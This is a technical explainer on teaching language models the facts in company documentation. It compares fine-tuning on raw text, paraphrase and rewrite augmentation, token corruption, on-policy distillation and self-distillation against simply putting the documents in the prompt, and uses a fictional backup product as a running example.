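A company's documentation is usually a manual or a set of help pages, and the easiest approach is to train the model on that text unchanged. In experiments with manuals, encyclopedia articles and news reports, models trained this way learned little that they could use to answer questions. Training on many rewritten versions of the text helped much more. But models given the text in the prompt, with no fine-tuning, usually did as well or better.

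### Why a memorised passage may not answer questions

Suppose a Tidemark passage reads "Removed items go to the Trash folder. Tidemark keeps deleted files for 30 days." After a few epochs of continued pre-training, the model may give "30" a probability close to 1 after exactly those words, and further training on them changes very little. A customer who asks about a folder lost last month uses almost none of those words, so the training may have hardly changed the model's answer.

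Word order matters too. If a passage says "The error code for a full disk is T-41", training raises the probability of "T-41" after "full disk". The model never has to produce "full disk" after "T-41", because the code comes last. But a customer sees the code on the screen and asks what it means. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to recall that B is A, which researchers call the reversal curse. They also cite evidence that models often can't recall a fact from the middle of a long document when asked about it directly.

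A model may also miss a connection that no single passage states. One Tidemark passage might say that free accounts are on the Basic plan, and another that the Basic plan allows three devices. *Continually self-improving AI*, a Stanford thesis, suggests that a model trained on such text can learn both statements without learning that a free account allows three devices.

Zhao and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Pro for 40 epochs on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sports events that happened after its training data ended. It then answered only 11% of questions about the articles correctly. In their larger set of experiments, which used roughly the same amount of training text for each fact, models trained on question-answer pairs were better at filling in a missing sentence in an article than models trained on articles. The difference in form between articles and test questions therefore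 doesn't fully explain why training on articles works less well.

### Ten paraphrases per passage

If a model answers wrongly because it ties a fact to one wording, training it on more wordings should help. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Wikipedia text about events in the United States between August and November 2023, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 910 four-option multiple-choice questions from the text. They trained three open models with 7 billion parameters on the text for up to five epochs, either alone or with ten GPT-4 paraphrases of each passage. They also gave the original models passages found by a search.

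| | Before training | Trained on the text | Trained with paraphrases | Untrained, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Before this training, the models scored above the 25% expected from guessing, so they could already work out some answers from older knowledge. Training on the original text raised two models' scores by a few points but lowered Llama 2's to below 25%. With paraphrases, all three models scored higher than before training, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases.

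The training loss dropped sharply each time the models began another pass through the data, which is a sign of memorisation. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that a model can memorise sentences without learning the facts they state, and suggest that paraphrases help because they state the relationships in a text in more ways. One paraphrase of the error-code sentence might be "T-41 means that the disk is full", which trains the model to go from the code to its meaning, as the customer needs.

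Even so, retrieval gained about four to six times as much as paraphrasing. The test somewhat favoured retrieval because each question came from a single passage, so the search only had to find that passage.

### Two IBM manuals

Writing paraphrases takes a capable model, and some companies can't send confidential documentation to an outside one. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, tried a cheaper source of variety at IBM. In each epoch, their method replaces a random selection of the input tokens with other tokens from the model's vocabulary, while the tokens the model has to predict stay the same:

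loss = − Σ log p(original token | corrupted tokens before it)

In one epoch, the model might read "Tidemark keeps violin files for" and have to predict "30". In the next, it might read "Tidemark keeps deleted files under". The researchers chose a replacement rate of 10%, 15% or 30% for each dataset. At 15%, the chance that a 100-token passage stays unchanged is less than one in ten million, so the model almost never sees the same input twice. It can't rely on one exact string of words and has to use the words that weren't replaced.

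Two of the test documents were IBM technical manuals. One, about 25,000 tokens long, covers automating tasks on IBM's FlashSystem storage. The other, 78,000 tokens long, covers running Red Hat OpenShift, a system for managing software in containers, on IBM mainframes. The researchers trained with LoRA and used results on a separate set of questions to decide when to stop. A language model then graded closed-book answers to 425 questions on the storage manual and 2,269 on the OpenShift manual.

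| Model and manual | Before training | Ordinary training on the text | Random tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, storage | 25.6% | 29.7% | 43.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, OpenShift | 11.8% | 14.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, storage | 35.1% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, OpenShift | 15.4% | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, storage | 17.9% | 24.2% | 22.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, OpenShift | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10.9% |

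For Mistral, ordinary training on the storage manual added about 17 correct answers out of 425, and replacing tokens added about 76. That is a large improvement, but Mistral still got more than half the questions wrong on one manual and nearly four in five wrong on the other. The method helped the other two models far less. On the storage manual, it put Qwen only five questions ahead of ordinary training and left Llama 2 slightly behind. A company using a different model may therefore not get Mistral's 14-point gain over ordinary training.

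More sophisticated ways of choosing the changes didn't help. For Mistral, random replacement worked better on average than using plausible substitutes or hiding the most informative words. Masking random tokens worked almost as well as random replacement, and worked better for Qwen on the storage manual.

Pulivarthi and colleagues tracked the loss on held-out questions while training on descriptions of 24 fictitious companies. With ordinary training, the loss reached its lowest point within the first seven epochs and then rose sharply. With either kind of random corruption, it stayed stable. A rising loss means that the model gives the correct answers less probability. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.20 to 0.02, its loss rises from 1.6 to 3.9, even if the model's top answer was wrong both times. Accuracy can therefore hold steady for a while as the loss climbs, so both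 are worth tracking.

The wrong answers resembled the correct ones. For example, the founder of one invented publisher was Emily Chen, a former kindergarten teacher, but after ordinary training the model named Emily Carter, a former graphic designer in advertising. A Tidemark customer could not spot a mistake like that.

Token replacement could cause wrong answers when documentation covers several versions. If the training text says "In Tidemark 5, deleted files stay for 30 days", the method will sometimes replace the "5" and still train the model to predict "30". That might teach the model to answer "30 days" whatever the version. Pulivarthi and colleagues didn't test this or report any results on what the models forgot. A cautious team could exempt product names and version numbers from replacement.

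### Forty versions of a news article

In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) examined how much the kind of rewriting matters. They used 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, with four questions on each, 468 in all. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat, whose original training data ended in September 2022, for two epochs on the articles plus 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 rewritten versions of each.

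One method paraphrased the article repeatedly with a single instruction. Another alternated between four instructions, which produced a version simple enough for a toddler, a Wikipedia-style version, a version in terse, difficult prose, and a set of questions and answers. Both methods improved recall steadily as the number of versions grew, while training on the articles alone helped only modestly. The four-instruction method worked best, bringing closed-book accuracy to within a few points of the model's score before this training with the right article in its prompt.

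Without the questions and answers, the other three styles did no better than plain paraphrasing. Training on the questions and answers alone worked better than training on the other three styles combined, which fits the results for question-answer training in FineTuneBench and in Zhao and colleagues' work. However, GPT-4o wrote both the rewritten versions and the test questions, so some training questions may have resembled the test questions. Abonizio and colleagues checked that the two sets didn't overlap, but they couldn't rule out that such similarities helped the model.

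They therefore repeated the experiment with Llama 2 rewriting its own training articles. Plain paraphrases by Llama 2 worked as well as GPT-4o's. Removing the questions and answers also reduced performance less than it had with GPT-4o, as one would expect if GPT-4o's questions had revealed something about the test. This suggests that a company with confidential documentation can use a small open model on its own computers to write helpful training text.

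A fifth method, in which a specialised model turned each article into instructions and responses, scored about the same as training on the articles alone and did the most harm to the fine-tuned model's general abilities. Because the articles were long, the researchers could show the specialised model only one example at a time, which they suspect lowered the quality of its output. So adding synthetic text isn't enough by itself to improve scores.

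### Thousands of versions

*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes rewriting much further. It used 200 short Wikipedia passages, about 30,000 tokens in total, or roughly three times the length of Tidemark's documentation. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote each passage following seven fixed instructions, such as explaining its key concepts, drawing up a mind map, working out its implications, or presenting it as a teacher would. The researchers then trained the same model on the rewritten passages and asked it 974 closed-book questions.

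Before training, the model answered 31% of the questions correctly. Training on five rewrites per passage, the number used in an earlier study, raised accuracy to 58%, and 27 rewrites raised it to 71%. With 3,200 rewrites per passage, or 120 million tokens, accuracy reached 91.3%. Without this training, the model scored 91.4% when the passages were in its prompt. Tidemark's 40 passages would require 1,080 texts at 27 rewrites each, or 128,000 at 3,200 each. The passages in the study come from a well-known public dataset, so the model's earlier training data probably included many of the facts, and facts about a private product would be harder to learn.

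Variety mattered more than volume. Tang and colleagues also produced 120 million tokens with a generator that other researchers had used reinforcement learning to train to write text that raises test scores. Its output was so repetitive that a standard compression program shrank samples of it 19-fold, compared with about 4-fold for the text from the seven instructions. A model trained on this repetitive text scored only 74%. Training on the same amount of simply rephrased text gave a score of 87%, so even one kind of rewriting helps a lot when there is enough text.

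EntiGraph, the method in *Continually self-improving AI*, generates text about connections that a source leaves unstated. A language model lists the people, places, objects and ideas in a document, then writes about how pairs and triples of them relate. For Tidemark, one such text might discuss free accounts together with device limits. GPT-4 turned 265 stories and articles, totaling 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens this way. Training on the generated text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on four-option questions from 39.5% to 56.2%, while training on the original text lowered it slightly. Using Tang and colleagues' simpler instructions to generate the same amount of text resulted in 57.0% accuracy on the same questions.

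A smaller test in the thesis is closer to product documentation. It used transcripts of 15 lectures from technical courses, about 124,000 tokens in total. Training on 32 million tokens of synthetic text that EntiGraph generated from them raised accuracy on exam questions from 48.3% to 53.9%, a modest gain for that much text.

Pulivarthi and colleagues combined rewriting with their own method on the fictitious companies. The table shows Mistral's accuracy with and without masking random input tokens.

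| Training text | Ordinary training | With masked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | 13.6% | 27.6% |
| Ten-fold paraphrasing | 27.4% | 43.4% |
| Ten-fold EntiGraph text | 36.1% | 53.1% |

Masking added 14 to 17 points in each row, so the two kinds of variety don't replace each other. Masking the original text did as well as ten-fold paraphrasing, with about 15% of the computation. But these results come from the model that benefited most from the method on the manuals.

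### Effects on what the model could already do

Abonizio and colleagues measured forgetting with seven public tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. The average score rose after training on a small amount of text, but they suspect this is an artefact. The tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers, which may suit raw pre-trained models better than chat models, and brief next-token training moves a chat model back towards a raw one. With more text, the average tended to fall, although repeated plain paraphrasing, which produced the least text, showed no clear decline.

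Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern on four general tests. Qwen's average barely changed, from 61.0% to 61.1%, after training on 11 million tokens of rewritten Wikipedia passages. Llama 3 8B's average fell from 58.6% to 54.3% after training on 455 million tokens of rewritten stories. Tang and colleagues deliberately left out ordinary web text, which the EntiGraph experiments mixed in to limit forgetting.

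A stable average on such tests is little evidence of how well the model answers questions about Tidemark. If new facts mainly damage old ones that resemble them, as Kaplan and colleagues' experiments suggest, the model could lose the answer about interrupted uploads while its scores on school science questions stay the same. The company still needs the held-out questions about the product's undocumented features, however much it rewrites.

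### What a rewriting model can add

Rewriting the training text risks adding claims that aren't in the original. Tang and colleagues print seven rewrites of a short passage about Sunnyside, a neighbourhood of Fresno, California. They told the model to keep to the text, but several rewrites went beyond it.

| Original passage | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Two avenues are the main roads through the area | The same avenues are its eastern and southern boundaries |
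| Builders developed it from the 1950s through the 1970s | Development took place in the 1950s and 1970s |
| The country club has a golf course by a named designer | The course is known for scenic views and a challenging layout |
| New home construction has recently surged | The cause is probably that the older homes need modernising |
| No description of Fresno | Fresno is the fifth-largest city in California |

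Some of these additions may be true, but the passage doesn't support them. Changing "through" to "and" drops a decade, and a model could similarly turn "up to 30 days" into "30 days". Instructions that ask for causes or implications are especially risky because they prompt the model to add new claims. If asked for the implications of Tidemark's retention period, a model might write that support staff can't recover files after 30 days, which the documentation may not say.

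The thesis reports that researchers read 150 random sentences of EntiGraph's output and judged about half to be subjective. The source supported 94% of the roughly 70 factual sentences, leaving about four unsupported. GPT-4 wrote the text, and a weaker model might do worse. A 6% error rate may be tolerable in a study of short stories, but it would mean about 60 unsupported claims in 1,000 factual sentences about Tidemark.

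Repeated errors are worse than scattered ones. If the rewriting model has learned the old retention period from the web, it may write "60 days" in many versions of the same passage, and training would then strengthen the answer the company is trying to replace. A check should therefore group errors by fact as well as counting them.

A reasonable procedure for Tidemark would be:

1. A script compares every number, version, command and menu name in a rewrite with the original passage, and flags any that the original lacks.
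2. A language model, preferably not the one that wrote the text, splits the rewrite into separate claims and marks each as supported by the passage, contradicted by it or absent from it. The team deletes or regenerates text that fails.
3. The same model checks that conditions in the original, such as a version or a type of account, are still attached to the right fact.
4. A person who knows the product reads a random sample.

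The script will raise some false alarms, for example when a rewrite correctly turns 30 days into "about a month". In the last step, if the person finds no errors in 150 sentences, the error rate is probably below about 2%. A sample can miss a mistake confined to one passage, so the person should also read at least one rewrite of each of the 40 passages.

### Putting the documentation in the prompt

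A simpler alternative to fine-tuning is to put the documents in the prompt. Many current models accept prompts of several hundred thousand tokens, so a company with a few dozen passages can often include all of them with every question. Tidemark's documentation comes to about 10,000 tokens, and the two IBM manuals together to about 103,000. Abonizio and colleagues couldn't fit all their articles in a prompt because Llama 2 accepts only about 4,000 tokens, so they kept to articles of at most 3,500 tokens and gave the model one at a time.

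When the model received the full article that a keyword search ranked highest, it was nearly as accurate as when the researchers supplied the correct article. Accuracy dropped significantly when the search instead selected five chunks of 512 tokens. Chunking can separate a statement from the sentence that identifies its subject, and some of the five chunks may come from other articles. If all the documentation fits in the prompt, it doesn't need to be searched or split into chunks.

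A small model can answer wrongly even when it has the right text. In the thesis, a search gave Llama 3 8B at least part of the right article for 99.6% of the questions, but the model answered only 60.4% correctly, about four points more than after EntiGraph training without retrieved text. GPT-4 answered 51.3% correctly without the articles and 86.1% with them. A stronger model may therefore gain more from documentation in the prompt than the experiments with small models suggest. Combining training with retrieval did slightly better than retrieval alone in the thesis and worse in Ovadia and colleagues' tests.

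Adding text to the prompt can also make answers worse. When Abonizio and colleagues put the best-matching news article before every question in their seven general tests, scores fell by more than they did after most kinds of training. The test was harsh, since a sensibly designed assistant wouldn't put a news report before a question about school science. They also used Llama 2, which is an old model. But Tidemark's makers should check that their assistant still handles questions the documentation doesn't cover.

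For a set of 40 passages, putting them in the prompt has other advantages. The weights don't change, so the model can't lose its answer about uploads, and when the retention period changes again, someone only has to edit a line. The main drawback is that the model must process about 10,000 extra tokens for each question, which takes time and money, although providers often charge less for text that repeats from one request to the next. Fine-tuning makes more sense if the assistant has to run on a small device or answer very quickly, or if the documentation is too long for the prompt.

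The company can settle this by putting the 40 passages in the base model's prompt and asking it the same questions as the fine-tuned model. If the company compares the fine-tuned model only with a base model that has no documentation, it could find a 20-point improvement and never learn that putting the passages in the prompt would have gained 40 points.

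## A company assistant trained on internal documents

A support assistant has to follow the customer's instructions as well as give correct information about the product. If a customer asks for three bullet points, an essay containing the correct retention period isn't much help. Developers train models to follow instructions after pre-training, and fine-tuning on documents can undo that training. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) measured both how much a model learned from the documents and how much of its ability to follow instructions it lost.

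### More knowledge, less obedience

Thinking Machines, an AI company that runs a fine-tuning service, trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents. Qwen3-8B is an open model that already followed instructions well. The company tested it on questions about the documents and on IF-eval, a public test of whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.

| Model | Company questions | IF-eval |
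|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone taught the model the most about the company but nearly halved its IF-eval score. The final model recovered almost all of that loss and scored only two points lower on company knowledge. It still got 59% of the company questions wrong. There is no result for the original model with the documents in its prompt.

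Thinking Machines doesn't say how many documents it used. It calls the training "mid-training", which usually means training on a large body of specialist text, so the damage might be smaller with 40 passages. But small sets can also do harm. *MixSD* used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to teach the same Qwen3-8B model facts about 50 invented people, places and other things. The model learned all the facts, but its average score on five tests of maths, coding and general knowledge fell from 72% to 46%. Most of the loss was in maths, perhaps because the short training answers made the model less likely to work through problems.

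IF-eval also says little about old facts. The 83% shows that the assistant's behaviour came back, not that its earlier knowledge did.

### Why chat data and LoRA weren't enough

The chat data consisted of prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of conversations and instructions, with answers that Qwen3-8B had written before the document training. Mixing these in helps the model keep responding as it did before. Answers from Qwen3-8B preserved its chat abilities better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, presumably because they were closer to what the model would have written.

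Training mixes with at least 30% chat data preserved most of the model's ability to follow instructions, but even 100% chat data didn't preserve all of it. In every mix, the IF-eval score fell during training and recovered only slightly as the learning rate came down. With LoRA, the model learned less about the company and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on its own answers, every practical learning rate lowered the model's IF-eval score. The company's explanation is that a finite batch of answers never exactly matches the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the sampled answer contains it. Training then pushes the word's score up by 0.5, even though the probability was already correct. These pushes cancel on average, but not within each batch. As the model drifts, the stored answers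 become less like the ones it would now write, and the errors build up.

### Scoring the model's own answers

On-policy distillation replaces the stored answers with new ones. "On-policy" means that the model trains on text it has just written itself. The fine-tuned model is the student, and the original Qwen3-8B is the teacher. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. The student answers 64 prompts from Tulu 3, four times each.
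2. The teacher reads these answers and computes the probability it would have given each token. It doesn't write anything.
3. The program scores each token by comparing the two models' probabilities.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

The score is

score = ln p(token | teacher) − ln p(token | student)

In an invented example, a user asks for bullet points, but the student starts with "The". If the student gave "The" a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the score is ln(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5. If the student had started with a dash, which it gave 0.10 and the teacher gave 0.70, the score would be about +1.9. When both models give a token the same probability, the score is zero and training does not push the student either way, which removes the problem with stored answers. Because the teacher never changes,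 its scores keep pulling the student back if the student drifts.

The negative of this score, averaged over the student's own tokens, is the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher). The penalty in Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation experiment used the opposite order, KL(teacher ‖ student), and this difference matters for teaching facts.

### Why the new facts survived

The teacher had not been trained on the company's documents. The Tulu 3 prompts were unrelated to those documents, so the teacher never scored an answer about the company. Its corrections could erase what the student had learned from the documents only through shared weights, and any such effect was too small to lower the score.

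The choice of prompts is therefore critical. If Tidemark's makers included a question about deleted files, the base model would score the new answer, "30", badly, and training would bring back the outdated answer, "60". For example, if the fine-tuned model gives "30" a probability of 0.90 and "60" 0.08, while the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.80, then "30" scores −2.2 and "60" scores +2.3. A question about interrupted uploads, which the base model answers correctly, might likewise help restore the correct answer, though Thinking Machines didn't try this.

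The score on company questions rose from 36% to 41% during the repair. Thinking Machines attributes the gain to the improvement in chat ability, which is plausible because a model that responds properly to a question is more likely to produce a fact it has stored. But chance is hard to rule out without knowing the number of test questions.

An earlier copy of the model may also be a better teacher than a stronger model. *OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers for maths training. When Qwen2.5-7B learned from a version of itself that had been through reinforcement learning, its maths score rose from 26% to 32% and its average on seven general tests stayed at about 50%. When it learned from the newer Qwen3-8B, which was similarly good at maths and slightly better on the general tests, its maths score fell to 24% and its general average to 47%.

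### Repairs by other teams

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes how distillation from an earlier checkpoint recovered 81% of what a model had lost on six benchmarks. The distillation prompts contained only maths and multiple-choice questions, yet the model also recovered most of its ability to extract answers from a text. The repair also changed behaviour that had nothing wrong with it. Tidemark's makers would therefore have to retest the 40 new facts after a repair, even if none of the prompts had mentioned them.

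The repair can also fail. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a Qwen3-8B model whose IF-eval score fell from 85% to 49% after training on medical questions, a drop similar to the one at Thinking Machines. The researchers then used two teachers at once, the original model for general prompts and the medical model for medical ones, but the score afterwards was still only 48%. The same procedure raised the score of a Qwen3-4B model trained for role-play from 68% to 80%, compared with 83% before the role-play training.

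Chen and colleagues found that the two teachers' corrections mostly pulled the weights in opposing directions. Giving each teacher separate training steps, and concentrating on answers where teacher and student differed most, raised the role-play model's average on nine general tests from 44% to 49%. But the corrections conflicted in both cases, so the conflict doesn't explain why only the medical repair failed. Thinking Machines avoided the conflict by using one teacher and not protecting the new knowledge.

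Thinking Machines suggests alternating between training a model on new documents and repairing it, to keep it up to date. Tidemark could do this with each release, although small errors may accumulate over several rounds. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn. They used a related method in which the teacher is a copy of the model that sees feedback on its answers. The model's score on a maths competition rose from 33% to 56% after the first stage, but fell back to 34% after the last. When the teacher's weights followed the student's more quickly, the model collapsed after the third stage. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model improved less at first but kept its gains.

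### A teacher that has seen the document

Thinking Machines repaired the model after it had learned the documents. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses on-policy distillation for the learning itself. Its method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), runs one model with two prompts. As the student, the model sees only the question and writes an answer. As the teacher, it sees the question together with a source text and a worked answer, and computes its own probabilities for each token the student wrote. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student learns to answer as if it had read the text.

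For Tidemark, the teacher's prompt would contain the passage about deleted files, and the student's prompt would contain only the customer's question. Unlike the model in Park and colleagues' failed runs, the student would have no passage to copy from.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the training cutoff of their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The articles totaled about 200,000 tokens, 20 times the length of Tidemark's documentation. GPT-5 wrote questions that each required several pieces of information, and GPT-5-mini graded the answers. Strict accuracy counts an answer only if every detail is correct. Lenient accuracy also accepts incomplete answers with no errors. Another set of questions depended on the articles without mentioning them directly, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025.

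| Method | Strict | Lenient | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Continued pre-training on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Base model with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% | 100% |

Training on questions and answers instead of continued pre-training raised strict accuracy by 71 points. SDFT added another nine points, and its advantage was larger on the indirect questions, where ordinary fine-tuning often fails. The untrained model still did slightly better when given the right article.

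When the teacher's prompt contained the article but no worked answer, strict accuracy fell to 75%, below that of supervised fine-tuning. With only the worked answer, it was lower still. A company would therefore need to write good answers as well as supply its passages.

SDFT took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. The student model also learned to use phrases such as "Based on the text", although it was given no source text. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss mostly fixed this.

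Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting only when they taught skills, such as using software tools, so the disaster test doesn't show which old abilities or facts the model lost. In the skill tests, SDFT preserved general abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did. Adding the Thinking Machines repair after supervised fine-tuning restored only part of the lost abilities.

SDFT may have better retention because it changes less of the model. *Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) analysed a simplified model that moves through a network of reasoning steps. Supervised fine-tuning changed the model's choices at every step of each example, while training with a teacher that had hints about the difficult steps changed its choices only at those steps. The proof covers reasoning but not stored facts, such as a retention period.

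### Models that cannot teach themselves

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from using SDFT to teach recent news. The table also includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

| Model | News: supervised fine-tuning | News: SDFT | TruthfulQA: before → supervised fine-tuning | TruthfulQA: before → SDFT |
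|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.8% | 10.3% | 58.6% → 36.8% | 58.6% → 53.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.5% | 7.8% | 53.5% → 36.5% | 53.5% → 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.3% | 5.8% | 54.5% → 38.5% | 54.5% → 53.4% |

SDFT protected the models' TruthfulQA scores, but the models barely learned the news. Zhu and colleagues point out that good retention is of little use if the models don't learn the new facts. They attribute the poor learning to the student's early answers. When the student has no information about an event, it generates a false statement, and the teacher then has to evaluate how to continue it.

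The gap between 89% and under 11% probably has other causes too. Zhu and colleagues gave the teacher the correct answer but no article, a set-up that had also done poorly for Shenfeld and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues also trained every method for the same number of epochs, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues tuned each method separately and found that SDFT benefited from longer training.

The supervised fine-tuning results support the earlier caution about IF-eval, since the drop in one score was a poor guide to the drops in the others. Llama's score fell by only two points on a broad knowledge test and six on IF-eval, but by 16 on TruthfulQA.

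Zhu and colleagues got better results when the student predicted each token of the correct answer instead of writing its own answer. The teacher, which had the full answer in its prompt, supplied the target probabilities. Models trained this way learned roughly as much news as models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but their TruthfulQA scores fell nearly as far.

The direction of the KL divergence also affects how well a model learns facts. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026), the teacher had learned the answers to 809 questions about 2026 and got 85% of them right. After reverse-KL distillation on the same questions, the student's score went from 11% to 10%. A similar run with a maths teacher raised the student's maths score from 17% to 24%.

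Reverse KL makes it hard for the student to learn an answer to which it gives very little probability. Suppose the teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.9, while the student gives it 0.001 and puts the rest on one wrong token. With forward KL, or KL(teacher ‖ student), the right token's score gets an upward push of about 0.9. With reverse KL, the push is only about 0.009, because each push is weighted by the student's probability for that token. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL in a test with invented facts, accuracy rose from 11% to 54% for one model and from 33% to 94% for another.

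Shenfeld and colleagues present SDFT with reverse KL but found that forward KL worked best in practice, which fits this result. Zhu and colleagues also used forward KL for SDFT, so choosing the right KL direction isn't enough. For Tidemark, reverse KL looks suitable for restoring an assistant's manners but not for teaching it the 30-day figure.

SDFT also works less well with small models, because it relies on the model to make good use of the example in the teacher's prompt. In Shenfeld and colleagues' science test, SDFT beat supervised fine-tuning by seven points with a 14-billion-parameter model and by four with a 7-billion one, but did worse with a 3-billion one. *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to smaller Qwen2.5 models.

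| Parameters | Chemistry: supervised fine-tuning | Chemistry: SDFT | Tool use: supervised fine-tuning | Tool use: SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 68.8% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 57.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 64.9% | 53.6% | 57.7% | 51.5% |
| 0.5 billion | 56.8% | 38.5% | 40.2% | 24.7% |

When Koh and colleagues had small models rewrite worked examples in their own words, accuracy fell to 60% on average. They instead have a somewhat larger model from the same family rewrite the examples, discard any rewrite whose final answer has changed, and then use ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Across four sets of tasks, this method scored 56% on average, compared with 52% for supervised fine-tuning on the original examples and 44% for SDFT. The models kept their general abilities about as well as with SDFT. The method needs no special loss function, so it would also work on a hosted service if the customer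 has access to a suitable larger model. To apply the same answer check, Tidemark would discard any rewritten answer that no longer says 30 days.

Results differ again for invented facts. In *MixSD*, on-policy self-distillation with eight sampled answers per question taught models of all three sizes at least 99% of the facts. It preserved general abilities better than supervised fine-tuning at 4 and 8 billion parameters, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on general tests fell from 57% to 5%, compared with 14% after supervised fine-tuning.

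*MixSD* proposes building each training answer from two versions of the original model, one given the fact and one not. A random draw decides which version supplies each token. When both versions were equally likely to be chosen, Qwen3-8B learned 97% of the facts and its average on general tests stayed at 72%. But when a fact replaces an old one, the version without the new fact would often supply the outdated value. Suppose the outdated value is "60". If that version produces it 80% of the time and is chosen half the time, about 40% of the training answers would contain "60". The paper reports good results on replaced facts too, but a company should check such answers before training on them.

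### Guessing without the documents

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 18% of the company questions correctly. Thinking Machines notes that a model that has never seen the documents "can only guess", so those questions must have been guessable. Some may have been yes/no questions or covered practices that most technology companies share. A lenient grader could also have accepted vague answers.

The other experiments asked about events that happened after the models' training data was collected, and the base models scored lower on them. They scored 11% on Tang and Yang's questions about 2026, at most 1.5% on Zhu and colleagues' questions about news, and zero on Shenfeld and colleagues' questions about disasters. Each disaster question asked for several specific details, which are hard to guess all at once.

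The final score of 41% may include correct guesses as well as learned answers. If the assistant still answered correctly the 18% of questions it could guess before training, it had learned the answers to 28% of the rest (23 of every 82). If training had made some of those guesses wrong, it had learned somewhat more. The overall scores can't distinguish these cases, but comparing its answers to each question before and after training could.

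The answers to many obvious questions about Tidemark are easy to guess. Backup programs can usually encrypt files and resume an upload, so a model that always says yes will do well on questions about features. The company could instead ask for a particular figure or menu name, and also ask about features that Tidemark lacks, such as tape backup. For an internal product, a question is a poor test of what fine-tuning taught the model if the base model repeatedly answers it correctly without the documentation. Tidemark is public, so the base model may have learned the answer in its original training rather than guessed it.

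## Grading answers about a product: a television manual and the available methods

Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to answer customers' questions about a Samsung television. The model always had a section of the user manual in its prompt, so the test measured how well it used the manual, not what it had memorised. But the researchers still had to decide what counts as a wrong answer about a product, as Tidemark's makers will.

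Professional annotators wrote 684 questions about the manual, of which 534 were used for training and 50 for the main test. A harder test used questions that customers posted in online forums, such as what the return policy is. The manual contained answers to only about a quarter of these.

The annotators had not written answers, so Llama-3 wrote them, and either the first author or GPT-4o corrected them. For comparison, Llama-3 and GPT-4o each wrote 416 questions and answers from the same parts of the manual, and GPT-4o corrected both sets. The researchers also made 100 "I don't know" examples by replacing the passage in a training prompt with an unrelated one and having Llama-3 respond. In a typical response, Llama-3 apologised that the section contained nothing about selecting Dynamic mode.

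The table shows how human reviewers graded 100 answers from each model, half of them to forum questions.

| Model | Contains invented facts | Good answer | Justified "I don't know" | Other faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, not fine-tuned | 13 | 51 | 24 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 9 | 59 | 29 | 3 |
| Llama-3, annotators' questions, answers corrected by hand | 14 | 48 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-3, annotators' questions, answers corrected by GPT-4o | 13 | 51 | 19 | 17 |
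| Llama-3, GPT-4o's questions and answers | 9 | 56 | 22 | 13 |
| Llama-3, its own questions and answers | 7 | 56 | 26 | 11 |
| The same, plus "I don't know" examples | 6 | 60 | 31 | 3 |

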